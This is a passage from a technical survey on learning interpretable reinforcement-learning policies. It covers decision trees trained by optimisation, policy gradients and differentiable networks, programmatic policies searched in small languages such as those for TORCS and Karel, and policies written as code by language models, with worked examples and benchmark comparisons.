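Here $\bar R(s,a)$ is the expected reward and $p_0(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$. The constraint means the agent leaves each state as often as it starts or arrives there, after discounting. In the two-state example with $\gamma=0.99$, "always right" has $x_{A,\text{right}}=100$ and a return of 100. "Always left" has $x_{A,\text{left}}=1$ and $x_{B,\text{left}}=99$, and its return is 2. The visit counts change with the policy, but the return is still the sum of these counts weighted by expected reward.

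With only these constraints, the solver would find a policy that alternates between the two states and earns about 250. Four more sets of binary variables restrict the policy to a tree of a chosen shape.

| Variable | Equals 1 when |
|---|---|
| $b_{m,j,k}$ | test $m$ compares feature $j$ with threshold $k$ |
| $d_{s,m}$ | state $s$ goes right at test $m$ |
| $c_{t,a}$ | leaf $t$ holds action $a$ |
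| $\pi_{s,a}$ | the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ |

Each test gets exactly one feature and threshold, and each leaf and each state get exactly one action. Because all the states are known in advance, a precomputed table lists which side of every threshold each state falls on, and $d$ can be computed from $b$ by addition.

Another constraint makes the policy match the tree. A leaf below two tests selects action $a$ in state $s$ when three conditions hold: the state branches toward the leaf at the first test, it does so again at the second, and the leaf holds action $a$. The constraint counts how many of the three hold, subtracts 2, and requires $\pi_{s,a}$ to be at least the result. This forces $\pi_{s,a}$ to 1 when all three hold and has no effect otherwise. A further constraint, $x_{s,a}\le \pi_{s,a}/(1-\gamma)$, sets the visit count to zero for any action the tree does not take.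 For actions it does take, the constraint has no effect, because the limit (100 when $\gamma=0.99$) is already the highest possible visit count.

As the solver runs, it finds better trees and lowers an upper bound on the return of any tree of that size. Once the best tree's return is within 0.01% of the bound, that tree is proved optimal for its size, to within that tolerance. Vos and Verwer allowed two hours on one processor core for trees of depth 3, which have at most seven tests and eight leaves, and got this proof on 7 of 13 tasks. The 16-square version of Frozen Lake, a game of crossing slippery ice without falling into a hole, needed 328 variables and two seconds. Tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, which has 2,424 states, needed 61,239 variables and 218,175 constraints, and the solver ran out of time. OMDT cannot handle cart-pole unless someone first divides its continuous readings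 into a finite set of states.

*SPOT* aims at larger problems by alternating two steps, much like the classical method of policy iteration. It first computes the value function of the current tree, and from that the Q-function $Q^{\text{old}}$. It then looks for the tree that maximises

$$\sum_s \Phi(s)\,Q^{\text{old}}(s,\pi(s))$$

with the weights $\Phi(s)$ held fixed. For any given tree, each state now contributes a separate term, so the search has to branch only on the tree's own features, thresholds and leaf actions, and not on variables for every state. A bound for a whole group of trees is also cheap. SPOT lets each state use whichever tree in the group suits it best, and computes this by checking the leaves that the state could reach. On *firewire*, a benchmark with 4,093 states, a commercial solver took 11,528 seconds for one such step, while SPOT's search took 16 seconds on ten cores.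 These times are for a single step, so they do not show how much faster SPOT is than OMDT on a whole task.

With fixed weights, the problem in the two-state example returns: the basic step switches from "always right" to "always left" and back again. SPOT's proof of convergence to an optimal policy assumes that some tree in the class can represent one, so it doesn't cover cases where the tree is too small to do so. In practice, SPOT adds random exploration, leaves about half of the tree's parameters unchanged in each round, and returns the best tree it has found.

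Given an hour each, SPOT achieved a higher return than OMDT on five of nine tasks at depth 3 and on seven at depth 4. SPOT sometimes did much better when it started from a tree that OMDT had found in five minutes. On *firewire* at depth 3, this raised the normalised return from OMDT's 0.05 to 0.64. Other gains are large only as percentages. On one network-protocol task, a 506% improvement was a rise from 0.0005 to 0.0029, while returns on the easier tasks reach 1.

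### Fitting trees to a policy gradient

Most reinforcement learning problems provide a simulator but no table of transition probabilities. Neural policies learn from simulators by gradient descent, which changes each weight slightly in the direction that improves the objective. This does not work for a tree's thresholds, because a small change to a threshold usually leaves the test's result unchanged. Suppose a cart-pole tree tests whether the pole angle $\theta$ is greater than 0.05, and the angle is 0.10. Raising the threshold to 0.06 has no effect, because the state still passes. The result changes only when the threshold reaches 0.10, so its derivative with respect to the threshold is zero everywhere except at 0.10, where it is undefined. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives between the objective and each parameter, so the threshold's gradient is also zero and gradient descent never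 moves it.

DTPO (decision tree policy optimisation), which Vos and Verwer based on PPO, gets round this by taking the gradient of the tree's outputs and leaving the thresholds to CART. Each leaf holds a probability for every action, and training starts from a single leaf with equal probabilities. In each round:

1. The tree plays for 10,000 steps. PPO's value network helps to estimate each action's advantage $\hat A_t$, or how much better it turned out than expected.
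2. DTPO computes the probabilities that the leaf should have given in each visited state. With $l_t$ as the logarithms of the current probabilities, $\sigma$ as the softmax function that turns scores into probabilities, and $\eta$ as the learning rate, the targets are

$$Y_t=\sigma\big(l_t+\eta\,\nabla L\big),\qquad L=\text{average over } t \text{ of }\ \hat A_t\,\frac{q_t}{p_t}$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability the current tree gave to the action it took, and $q_t$ is the probability the same action would have if the scores $l_t$ were changed.

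3. The regression version of CART fits a new tree to these targets.
4. The new tree replaces the old one if it improves $L$.

For a single state considered alone, with a 50% chance of each push, an advantage of 1 for pushing right, and $\eta=1$, the gradient is 0.5 for right and −0.5 for left, so the target probability of pushing right is 0.73. Other states get different targets, and CART places its tests where they best separate high targets from low ones. This improves the thresholds without computing gradients for them.

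Each round builds a new tree, so a bad early test can disappear later. Some older methods only add tests to a growing tree and cannot undo a mistake. But rebuilding discards everything from earlier rounds except what the latest batch contains, so the batches must be large. Vos and Verwer ran 1,500 rounds, about 15 million steps, and found that batches of 50,000 steps could help on harder tasks.

### Information loss

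During training, DTPO's tree samples actions from the probabilities in its leaves. After training, DTPO converts the tree to a policy that always takes the most probable action, which makes the policy easier to read but can lower the return.

In the two-state example, a single leaf that goes left with probability 3/8 earns about 1.56 points per step in the long run, because the agent visits both states and often happens to choose the better action in each. The leaf's most probable action is to go right, but always going right earns only 1 point per step, less than the 1.5 earned by choosing left or right with equal probability. Vos and Verwer likewise note that, with OMDT, the best small deterministic tree can do worse than random actions.

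Information loss is the return that disappears between the policy that training produced and the policy that someone deploys after hardening or distilling it:

$$\text{information loss}=J(\pi_{\text{trained}})-J(\pi_{\text{deployed}})$$

where $J$ is the expected return. In the example it is about 0.56 points per step. The representation gap is a separate matter. No single leaf can go left in A and right in B, however anyone trains it, so a one-leaf tree cannot earn the 2.5 points per step that this policy earns. A method that compared only deterministic leaves from the start would have no information loss, but it would still earn just 1 point per step. DTPO limits the damage by testing a deterministic copy of the tree every ten rounds and returning the best copy.

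Soft trees can lose much more. A soft tree replaces each yes-or-no test with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. At $\theta = 0.10$, a soft version of the test above might output a mix of 62% of the "yes" branch's output and 38% of the "no" branch's. Every threshold then has a useful gradient. Getting a readable tree requires rounding these percentages to 0 or 100, which changes the policy most in states near a threshold. Vos and Verwer warn that hardened trees can perform much worse than the soft trees they came from. They also ran a soft-tree method in the OMDT experiments but left it out of the comparison because its trees did no better than random actions.

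### Gradient descent through hard tests

The straight-through estimator avoids the final rounding. The tree uses hard tests whenever it acts, and the calculation of the gradient treats them as soft. For a test of feature $x_j$ against threshold $\tau$, let $z=x_j-\tau$ and let $\sigma$ now stand for the sigmoid. Then

$$h=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \sigma(z)>\tfrac12\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\text{and, for the gradient only,}\qquad \frac{\partial h}{\partial z}\approx\sigma'(z)$$

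Suppose the "yes" branch pushes right with probability 0.9 and the "no" branch with probability 0.2. The tree pushes right with probability $0.9h+0.2(1-h)$. With the pole at 0.10 and the threshold at 0.05, $h=1$, so this probability is 0.9 and its true derivative with respect to $\tau$ is zero. The straight-through estimate of the derivative is $-0.7\,\sigma'(0.05)$, or about −0.17. If pushing right turns out badly, the update raises the threshold a little. After enough such updates, the threshold passes 0.10 and the state moves to the "no" branch.

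SYMPOL (symbolic on-policy reinforcement learning) trains axis-aligned trees in this way, and VESPA, a later verification method, starts from SYMPOL trees. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, Marton (2026) explains that gradient descent, unlike CART, adjusts all of the tree's parameters together. He claims that this allows interpretable reinforcement learning "without information loss". This holds for the tests, because the agent already uses hard tests in training and they need no rounding afterwards. But training can still stop at a poor tree, because the updates use the gradient of a smoother function than the one that chooses the actions.

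### Networks that equal a tree

DTSemNet, introduced by Panda, Genest and colleagues (2024) in *Vanilla Gradient Descent for Oblique Decision Trees*, removes this mismatch for tasks with a fixed set of actions. It is a network whose highest output always belongs to the leaf that an oblique tree would choose. Each test computes a weighted sum $z_i$ of the features, and the network splits it into $\max(0,z_i)$, which is positive when the answer is yes, and $\max(0,-z_i)$, which is positive when the answer is no. A leaf's score is the sum of these numbers over all the tests, excluding any that contradict the path to the leaf.

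Suppose a cart-pole tree tests $3\theta+\omega>0$ at its root and $v-0.5>0$ below the root's "yes" branch. When $\theta=0.10$, $\omega=-0.25$ and $v=0.3$, the left side of the root test is 0.05 and the left side of the velocity test is −0.2.

| Path to the leaf | From the root test | From the velocity test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Yes, then no | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Yes, then yes | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

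The correct leaf contradicts none of the test results, so it gets the full total of 0.25. Every other leaf contradicts at least one result, so its score omits a positive number and is lower. The first leaf's path doesn't include the velocity test, so its score counts both halves of that test's result. Each action's score is the highest among its leaves. The network has ordinary gradients, so PPO can train it in place of the usual policy network, and the trained weights are the tests of the finished tree. PPO still turns the scores into probabilities during exploration, so the tree exactly matches the network only when the network takes its highest-scoring action.

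Continuous actions, such as how hard to fire an engine, complicate this. Each leaf then holds a linear formula for the action, and choosing one leaf's formula is again a discrete step with no gradient. The 2024 version used one straight-through step here. Its successor, *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (Panda, Genest and Easwaran, 2026), blends the formulas of the $k$ highest-scoring leaves and reduces $k$ during training, for instance from 4 to 1. Once $k$ reaches 1, the tests stay fixed and only the formulas continue to improve.

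In a small regression experiment, Panda and colleagues took a tree of height 5 in which every parameter was correct except the two weights of the root test. Straight-through training settled on the wrong weights, while training that blended two leaves moved the weights steadily towards the correct values. On a medical-imaging dataset, only 8 leaves of the straight-through tree received more than 180 examples each, compared with 20 leaves with blending. When the number of blended leaves, $k$, is fixed, the gradient is that of the function that produces the output. Moving from two leaves to one still changes the function and can lose information, so the last phase of training has to compensate for any loss.

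### Trees against trees

Whether direct training beats extraction depends heavily on the optimiser. Vos and Verwer's comparison of OMDT with VIPER is the clearest test, because they gave VIPER a perfect teacher with exact Q-values. Both methods produced axis-aligned trees of depth 3. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best possible policy of any size gets 1.

| Task | VIPER | OMDT after two hours |
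|---|---|---|
| Blackjack | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, 4×4 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Frozen Lake, 12×12 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| XOR | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Tiger chasing an antelope | −0.10 | 0.52 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.80 | 0.43 |

OMDT matched or beat VIPER on 11 of the 13 tasks. On the large Frozen Lake, the perfect policy that VIPER copies often crosses the right side of the map. VIPER used some of its tree's leaves to copy the moves there, but the simpler tree policy rarely reached that side and had too few leaves left to avoid the holes on the left.

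XOR has a different explanation. The correct action depends on two coordinates jointly, so a single test on either one gives CART almost no useful information. OMDT's perfect score shows that a tree of depth 3 can express the optimal policy, so the teacher was a suitable target and CART failed to fit it. Part of OMDT's advantage over VIPER therefore comes from searching all the tests together, and would remain if the two methods had the same objective.

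The advantage of direct training mostly disappears when only a simulator is available instead of a full model. Vos and Verwer compared DTPO with VIPER on 17 tasks, using trees of at most 16 leaves, three random seeds and a DQN as VIPER's teacher. VIPER had the higher average on ten of them. On the large Frozen Lake, it reached the goal in 62% of episodes and DTPO in 15%, the opposite of the OMDT result. OMDT gets the goal's location from the transition table, whereas a policy-gradient method learns nothing until its agent reaches the goal by chance, and PPO's neural policy almost never did. DTPO was clearly better where the DQN had failed and left VIPER nothing useful to copy, as in the tiger task, where DTPO scored 1.00 and VIPER 0.27.

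The ranking on a single task can also change with the set-up. On the version of cart-pole where the pole starts hanging down, VIPER averaged 444 with 16 leaves, while DTPO averaged 414. When Vos and Verwer gave DTPO larger batches and took the best of six runs, DTPO scored higher than VIPER at that size.

DTSemNet's results look stronger, but they mix oblique and axis-aligned trees. Panda and colleagues fixed the tree height for each task and averaged five training runs. Two of the other methods, DGT (dense gradient trees) and ICCT (interpretable continuous control trees), also learn directly from reward, using straight-through gradients. DGT trains oblique trees, and ICCT trains axis-aligned ones.

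| Task | DTSemNet (oblique) | DGT (oblique) | ICCT (axis-aligned) | VIPER (axis-aligned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 500 | 496 | 499.95 |
| Acrobot | −82.5 | −83.1 | −88.6 | −83.9 |
| LunarLander | 252.5 | 183.6 | −85 | 86.7 |
| Zerglings | 15.5 | 8.2 | 9.4 | 10.6 |

On LunarLander, DTSemNet beat VIPER by 166 points when both trees had up to 32 leaves. But DTSemNet's tree is more complex for a reader than a VIPER tree of the same height, because its 31 tests each have eight weights and a threshold (279 numbers in all), while each of VIPER's tests has one feature and one threshold. VIPER's tree also scored about 158 points below its teacher's 245. VIPER could pass 200 points with more than 1,300 leaves, so much of that loss probably came from the smaller tree's limited ability to represent the teacher's policy.

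Comparisons between trees of the same kind are more informative. Among the oblique trees, DTSemNet did at least as well as DGT on every task, which supports training without approximate gradients. Among the axis-aligned trees, VIPER's extracted trees beat ICCT's directly trained trees of equal height on all four tasks.

ICCT was designed for continuous actions, where it did far better. On BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot, it averaged 301 with trees of height 6, close to DTSemNet's 310. Its score fell to 177 at height 7 and 112 at height 8, while DTSemNet stayed above 300 at all three heights. Panda and colleagues attribute the decline to ICCT's approximate gradients. The representation gap cannot explain it, because a taller tree can express everything that a shorter one can.

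## Searching for a policy in a small programming language

Programs vary in form much more than decision trees do, so someone has to write a grammar (a set of rules for building expressions) before the search can start. The grammar fixes which policies are possible, limits what the agent can sense, and largely determines how hard the search will be.

### A grammar for driving

Verma and colleagues wrote their car-racing language for a simulator called TORCS. The agent receives 29 sensor readings at each step and sets the accelerator and the steering. In plain notation, the rules are:

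```
program:     a controller
             or: if test then program else program
test:        constant + weighted sum of latest readings > 0
             or: two tests joined by "and" or "or"
controller:  c1*P + c2*I + c3*D, where
             P = target - latest reading
             I = sum of (target - reading) over the last five readings
             D = previous reading - latest reading
```

The last rule describes a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, which engineers have long used to hold a quantity at a target, such as the temperature of a room. The proportional term responds to the present error, the integral term responds to an error that persists, and the derivative term damps sudden changes. Each controller reads one sensor. Programs in this grammar can react only to the last five readings.

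The number of possible programs is still large. If every test and every controller uses just one of the 29 sensors, a program with one "if" (one test and two controllers) can combine sensors in $29^3$, or 24,389, ways. Verma and colleagues allowed up to five nested ifs, which gives $29^{11}$, or about $10^{16}$, combinations for each way of nesting them, not counting the choice of constants.

A restricted grammar like this is called a sketch. It is a small part of a broader language that allows arbitrary arithmetic on past readings. A search of the broader language found no program within the 12-hour limit that could complete a lap.

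### Reading the acceleration program

The search found this program for the accelerator on a track called Aalborg. RPM is the engine-speed reading, and TrackPos is the car's distance from the centre line:

```
if  -0.001 < TrackPos < 0.001
then  3.97*(0.44 - RPM) + 0.01*(sum of 0.44 - RPM, last five)
      + 48.79*(previous RPM - RPM)
else  3.97*(0.40 - RPM) + 0.01*(sum of 0.40 - RPM, last five)
      + 48.79*(previous RPM - RPM)
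```

This is the program mentioned earlier that has two target engine speeds. Each branch is a PID controller, and the program does not use the other 27 sensors.

Suppose the last five engine-speed readings are 0.392, 0.394, 0.396, 0.398 and 0.400, and TrackPos is 0.0005. The car is inside the central strip, so the target is 0.44. The first term is 3.97 × 0.04 = 0.159. The five errors add up to 0.22, so the second term is 0.002. The engine speed has just risen by 0.002, so the third term is 48.79 × −0.002 = −0.098. The output is 0.063, a light press on the accelerator. If the car were just outside the strip, the same readings would give −0.097. The simulator clips values outside the permitted range.

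The two controllers have identical coefficients, so the "if" only adds 0.16 to the output when the car is centred. Tests by Verma and colleagues suggest that the "if" matters little. Programs without ifs took 2:45 to lap Aalborg, compared with 2:39 for programs that could use them. On an easier track, CG-Speedway-1, the difference was 0.04 seconds. Most of this policy is therefore a single PID controller. The steering program for Aalborg is also a single PID controller, with no ifs, and it steers towards a TrackPos of zero.

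### NDPS: searching near a network

Verma and colleagues found these programs with neurally directed program search (NDPS), which uses a trained network as a guide:

1. Train a network to drive, and record its sensor readings and actions over one lap.
2. List program templates, shortest first. A template is a program with blanks for its constants.
3. Choose constants that make each template's outputs match the network's as closely as possible. Run the closest programs in the simulator, and start from the one with the highest reward.
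4. Race a lap with the current program and add the network's labels for that lap to the data, as in DAgger.
5. Create neighbours of the current program by deleting parts of it and regrowing them from the grammar. Refit the constants, and move to the neighbour that is closest to the network.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the reward stops improving.

NDPS sets the constants with Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of how the mismatch depends on the constants and uses it to pick the next values to try. This worked less well for tasks with only a few possible actions. On cart-pole, it averaged 143 out of 200, while fitting the constants with a logic solver gave 183.

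NDPS compares programs by their distance from a neural network, though in principle it could skip the network and use reward. A small edit to a program can change its reward erratically, while its distance from the network changes more steadily. Verma and colleagues tested this by removing one part of the method at a time.

| Version of the search | Lap time, CG-Speedway-1 | Lap time, Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
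| Full NDPS | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| Without the network | 2:07.09 | none finished |
| Without step 4 | none finished | none finished |
| Without the sketch | none finished | none finished |

### The representation gap

The network that guided NDPS lapped Aalborg in 1:50, about 49 seconds faster than the program. One possible reason is the representation gap: switching between PID controllers may be unable to express the way the network drives. The search may also have missed better programs that the grammar does allow. With $J$ as the expected return and $\pi^*$ as the best program in the language, the total loss splits in two:

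$$J(\text{teacher})-J(\text{student})=\underbrace{J(\text{teacher})-J(\pi^*)}_{\text{limit of the language}}+\underbrace{J(\pi^*)-J(\text{student})}_{\text{failure of the search}}$$

Only a larger language can reduce the loss due to the language's limits, but better search or a better imitation target can reduce the rest. This split is hard to measure because nobody knows $\pi^*$ for a racing track. However, finding a faster program in the same language shows that some of the loss came from the search.

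### PROPEL: keeping the teacher within reach

*Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Le and colleagues, 2019) presents PROPEL, a method that found such programs. PROPEL builds a new teacher in each round by adding a small neural correction to the current program, whereas NDPS trains its teacher once, regardless of what the language can express.

The combined policy is $h=\pi+\lambda f$, where $\pi$ is the program, $f$ is a network and $\lambda$ is a small number. Each round has two steps. In the first, the program stays fixed and gradient descent trains the network to reduce the expected cost $C$ of the combined policy, with learning rate $\eta$:

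$$f \leftarrow f-\eta\lambda\,\nabla_f\, C(\pi+\lambda f)$$

This avoids having to differentiate the program. The second step, called projection, replaces the combined policy with the program closest to it:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}=\arg\min_{\pi'\in\Pi}\lVert \pi'-h\rVert^2$$

In practice, this step is a DAgger loop around a program search like the one in NDPS. If the current program sets the accelerator to 0.06 in some bend, and the network outputs 0.5 there with $\lambda=0.1$, the target for the next program is $0.06 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.11$. A program in the language is more likely to be able to match a target this close to the current program than the output of an independently trained network.

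The guarantee concerns the average cost of the programs from $T$ rounds, compared with the best program in the language:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}C(\pi_t)\right]-C(\pi^*)=O\!\left(\sigma\sqrt{\frac1T+\epsilon}+\beta\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ measures the noise in the gradient estimates, $\beta$ their bias, and $\epsilon$ the error of the projection step. If $\sigma=1$, $\epsilon=0.01$ and $\beta=0$, the expression is 0.14 after 100 rounds and 0.10 after 10,000. Further rounds barely reduce it because the projection error remains, but the errors do not accumulate from round to round.

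The proof assumes that the cost is convex, meaning that the average of two policies has a cost no higher than the average of their costs. This assumption fails in driving, because if one policy passes an obstacle on the left and another on the right, averaging their steering takes the car straight into it. The theorem therefore explains why the two steps make sense, but it does not guarantee a good driving program.

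Verma and colleagues ran PROPEL and NDPS 25 times on each of five tracks. The table gives median lap times in seconds, with "crash" where more than half of the runs failed to complete a lap.

| Track | PROPEL's starting program | Network | NDPS | PROPEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track | 313 | 79 | 108 | 94 |
| E-Road | 323 | 90 | 127 | 119 |
| Aalborg | 244 | 101 | 163 | 147 |
| Ruudskogen | 340 | crash | crash | 125 |
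| Alpine-2 | 403 | crash | crash | 257 |

PROPEL found faster programs than NDPS using a simplified version of the same language, so NDPS's search was part of the reason its programs were slower than the network. The language also seems to limit speed. On Aalborg, trees that VIPER copied from the network took 111 seconds, compared with 101 for the network and 163 for NDPS. PROPEL's trees were also faster than its PID programs on all five tracks.

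NDPS crashed exactly as often as the network on every track, as expected when each program copies one network. PROPEL began with a simple hand-written PID controller that was slow but never crashed. When Verma and colleagues started it from trained networks instead, its agents also failed on several tracks. PROPEL's success on Ruudskogen and Alpine-2 therefore owes a good deal to the hand-written controller.

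### State machines with a teacher that adapts

A teacher can also change its behaviour to suit the student. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize* (Inala, Bastani and colleagues, 2020) used such a teacher to learn state machines, including policies for the parking task described earlier. A parking policy changes modes based on conditions that each compare one observation with a constant, and these conditions can be joined by "and" or "or".

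The teacher produces a plain list of actions for one starting position, with no tests or loops. As Rajabpour and colleagues describe it, training alternates between the two:

1. The teacher looks for a list of actions that earns a high return and stays close to what the student would do.
2. The student groups similar parts of the teacher's lists into modes.
3. A discrete search finds the conditions for switching between modes.

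If the teacher's first solution turns the wheel to twenty slightly different angles, a machine with a few fixed actions cannot copy it. The penalty for departing from the student favours solutions that hold one angle for a long stretch and then another, which two modes can express. The method is called adaptive teaching because the teacher adjusts in this way. It makes closeness to the student part of what the teacher optimises, whereas PROPEL deals with the representation gap by limiting how far its teacher can move in each round.

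The resulting machine can repeat its modes as many times as a parking space requires, even though none of the teacher's lists contains a loop. Good machines are difficult to find. When Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 on the parking task, only two could leave the space from all 100 test positions drawn from the training conditions. Larger machines are even harder to find because the number of possible switches between modes grows with the square of the number of modes, from 12 switches with four modes to 90 with ten.

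### Learning without a teacher

In *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning without Oracles*, Qiu and Zhu (2022) learn programmatic policies without a teacher. They object that earlier methods examine program structures one at a time and choose among them greedily. They instead use a language of differentiable programs, which reinforcement learning can train by following gradients of the reward.

A program can make an "if" differentiable by blending its two branches, as a soft tree does, and the choice of program structure can be made differentiable in a similar way. Suppose one position in a program could hold either a controller that outputs 0.3 or an "if" expression that outputs −0.1. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the blended output is 0.14. If a larger output would increase the reward, gradient ascent increases the controller's weight. A learner can therefore adjust the structure and the constants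 together, then keep the expressions with the largest weights.

Training without a teacher avoids errors in copying one, but the language still tightly limits which policies the program can express. Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis (2024) point out in *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies* that these programs are identical to oblique decision trees, so they have no loops or memory. Qiu and Zhu extend them by combining functions learned for general skills into larger programs for new tasks.

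### LEAPS: turning programs into vectors

Loops make gradient methods much harder to use, because a small edit can change everything the agent does. Researchers have studied this problem mostly in the grid world Karel, where a robot can move, turn, and pick up or put down markers. The robot can sense only whether the cells in front and to either side are clear, and whether there is a marker where it stands. Carvalho and colleagues print this program for a task called Seeder, in which the robot has to put one marker in every empty cell:

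```
while no marker here:
    put marker
    move
    move
    while marker here:
        turn right
        move
```

The program earns the maximum return. It also has a simple kind of memory, the line at which it has paused. In a cell without a marker, the robot puts one down if the program is at the top of the loop, but moves on if it has made only the first of the loop's two moves.

Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, tried to make the space of such programs smoother. Their system, LEAPS, first learns to represent programs as vectors (lists of numbers), then searches the space of these vectors, called the latent space. To learn the representation, they generated 50,000 random Karel programs, averaging about 18 symbols, and trained one network to turn a program into a vector and another to turn the vector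 back into a program.

Three training objectives shape the space of program vectors. The first rewards reproducing the program's text. The second rewards reproducing its behaviour, since "repeat twice: move" and "move, move" differ as text but do the same thing. Its score is the share of steps before the actions of the original and reconstructed programs first differ, so two ten-step runs that agree for the first six steps score 0.6. The third trains another network to predict the program's actions from only the vector and the robot's state. Together, these objectives should place programs with similar behaviour close to each other.

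LEAPS then searches for a program for a particular task with the cross-entropy method:

1. Sample a batch of vectors from a probability distribution.
2. Turn each vector into a program and run it.
3. Shift the distribution towards the vectors whose programs earned the most.
4. Repeat until the results settle or the budget runs out.

The search uses only the task's reward, and it uses the same latent space for every task. LEAPS earned the maximum return of 1.00 on a 12×12 staircase and an 8×8 maze. It averaged 0.45 on Harvester, where the robot must collect a marker from every cell, and 0.18 on CleanHouse, where it must collect markers along the walls of many rooms.

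LEAPS has no teacher to imitate, but it searches a latent space learned from random programs. Programs unlike those can be hard to find, even if the language can express them. Trivedi and colleagues blame this for the result on Harvester, where their handwritten solution was longer and more complex than most of the 50,000 training programs.

### Plain search catches up

To test whether the latent space was needed, Carvalho and colleagues tried hill climbing, one of the simplest search methods, directly on the text of programs. The search starts with a random program and creates 250 variants, each by deleting a random part and regrowing it from the grammar. If the best variant earns more than the current program, the search continues from that variant. Otherwise it restarts from a new random program. It tries up to one million programs in total.

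They compared this with LEAPS, with HPRL (a later system that composes several programs from a latent space), and with their own beam search, which keeps the 16 most promising candidates as it moves through the latent space. All four methods scored 1.00 on the staircase and the maze. The other average returns were:

| Task | LEAPS | HPRL | Beam search in latent space | Hill climbing on programs |
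|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopOff | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| FourCorners | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CleanHouse | 0.18 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Seeder | 0.51 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OneStroke | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| DoorKey | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Snake | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.65 |

Hill climbing matched or beat the other methods on every task. The LEAPS and HPRL figures come from the original papers, so the search budgets may differ. Beam search through a latent space of this kind solved all of the first four tasks, which shows that many of LEAPS's low scores were not caused by the latent space.

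The remaining difference is clearest in DoorKey, where the robot earns 0.5 for picking up a marker, which opens a door, and another 0.5 for reaching a goal in the next room. Every latent search stopped at 0.5. To test whether the latent space lacked better programs, Carvalho and colleagues converted a program that scored 0.94 to a vector. Converting the vector back produced a different program that scored −0.5, but hill climbing from that vector reached 0.72. The latent space therefore did contain programs that beat 0.5, but ordinary searches from 10,000 random starting points had not found them.

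Those searches were part of a more controlled comparison, which used hill climbing in both spaces and measured how often it reached a given return before getting stuck. The program space was never worse than the latent space and often much better. The two spaces were similar in how alike neighbouring programs behaved, so that does not explain the difference. Apparently a space can be smooth in behaviour, as LEAPS intended, without leading a search towards high reward. Creating a variant was also faster in the program space, taking about 2 milliseconds compared with 29 in the latent space.

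Later work uses plain search as a baseline. *InnateCoder* (2025) treats it as the state of the art in Karel and MicroRTS, a small strategy game. Other work still learns models of programs. *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (2026) trains a decision transformer, a network that predicts sequences, on the LEAPS programs and compares its Karel results with LEAPS's. Beating LEAPS alone would not show that the training was worthwhile, because hill climbing needs no training.

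### How much the designer has already solved

One objection to all these methods is that the designer of the language has already supplied much of the solution. In TORCS, Verma and colleagues knew that PID controllers could drive a car, and they built the grammar from them. The search then had to choose a sensor, a target and three coefficients, plus an "if" that hardly mattered. PROPEL also started from a working controller. Even plain search in Karel draws on the designer's knowledge. Its random programs follow hand-set probabilities, taken from LEAPS, under which half of all basic actions are "move" and half of all sensor checks test whether the way ahead is clear.

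A policy's inputs may matter as much as its structure. Rajabpour and colleagues gave an ordinary neural network, with no loops or grammar, the same narrow view of the Karel grid that the programs have, along with the network's own last action. On the small grids used for training, it scored 1.00 on four of five tasks and 0.59 on Harvester, matching or beating LEAPS on all five.

*Few-Shot Bayesian Imitation Learning with Logical Program Policies* (2019) describes a tradeoff between hand design and search size. Policies written in logic are easy to learn, but a researcher has to design every predicate by hand. Searching a small language avoids some of that work, but the search can be impractically large even for moderately sophisticated policies. NDPS, for example, failed without its sketch.

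Proponents usually reply that supplying knowledge is the purpose of the approach. *Programmatic reinforcement learning* defines the field as the study of algorithms that use partial symbolic knowledge, expressed in a language, to learn good behaviour from limited data. Engineers often know what kind of controller suits a machine but not the right constants, and a grammar lets them write down what they know in a form others can inspect. The designer also doesn't have to solve each task separately. All ten tasks above used the same Karel language, and nobody wrote the Seeder program by hand.

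This is a good argument for using such languages when the designer has relevant knowledge, but it does not show that programs learn better than networks from the same knowledge. On Ruudskogen and Alpine-2, for example, PROPEL started with a controller that could already finish a lap, while the network was trained from scratch. A fair test would give the network that controller too.

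## Policies written as code by language models

In the Karel and racing experiments, new programs came from random edits within a grammar that a researcher had written. A large language model trained on a vast amount of published code can write a plausible policy in Python at the first attempt. Several groups have therefore replaced the random edits with a language model, but they still keep or discard each program according to the return it earns.

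### Acting and writing the actor

A language model can control an agent directly or write a program that does. In direct control, the model receives a text description of the current state at every step and replies with an action. The policy is then the language model itself, a far larger network than the ones researchers wanted to replace. In the second approach, the model may revise the program many times during development, but the finished program picks every action without the model, and people can read it.

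The two arrangements differ greatly in how long they take to choose an action. *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) timed four ways of doing this in Atari games.

| Method | What picks the action | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Code to Control | A written program | 11.4 microseconds |
| PPO | A policy network | 76.5 microseconds |
| WorldCoder | A planner using a written model of the game | 46 milliseconds |
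| ReAct | A language model | 1.29 seconds |

A game running at 60 frames a second leaves about 17 milliseconds per frame, so only the program and the network could respond to every frame. The program's time excludes detecting the objects on the screen, because the program is given a list of them. In Flappy Bird, where the player steers a bird through gaps between pipes, ReAct used 44.5 million tokens (word fragments) to reach a score of 5. Writing and revising a program took 96,000 tokens, and that program kept the bird flying until the 20,000-step limit.

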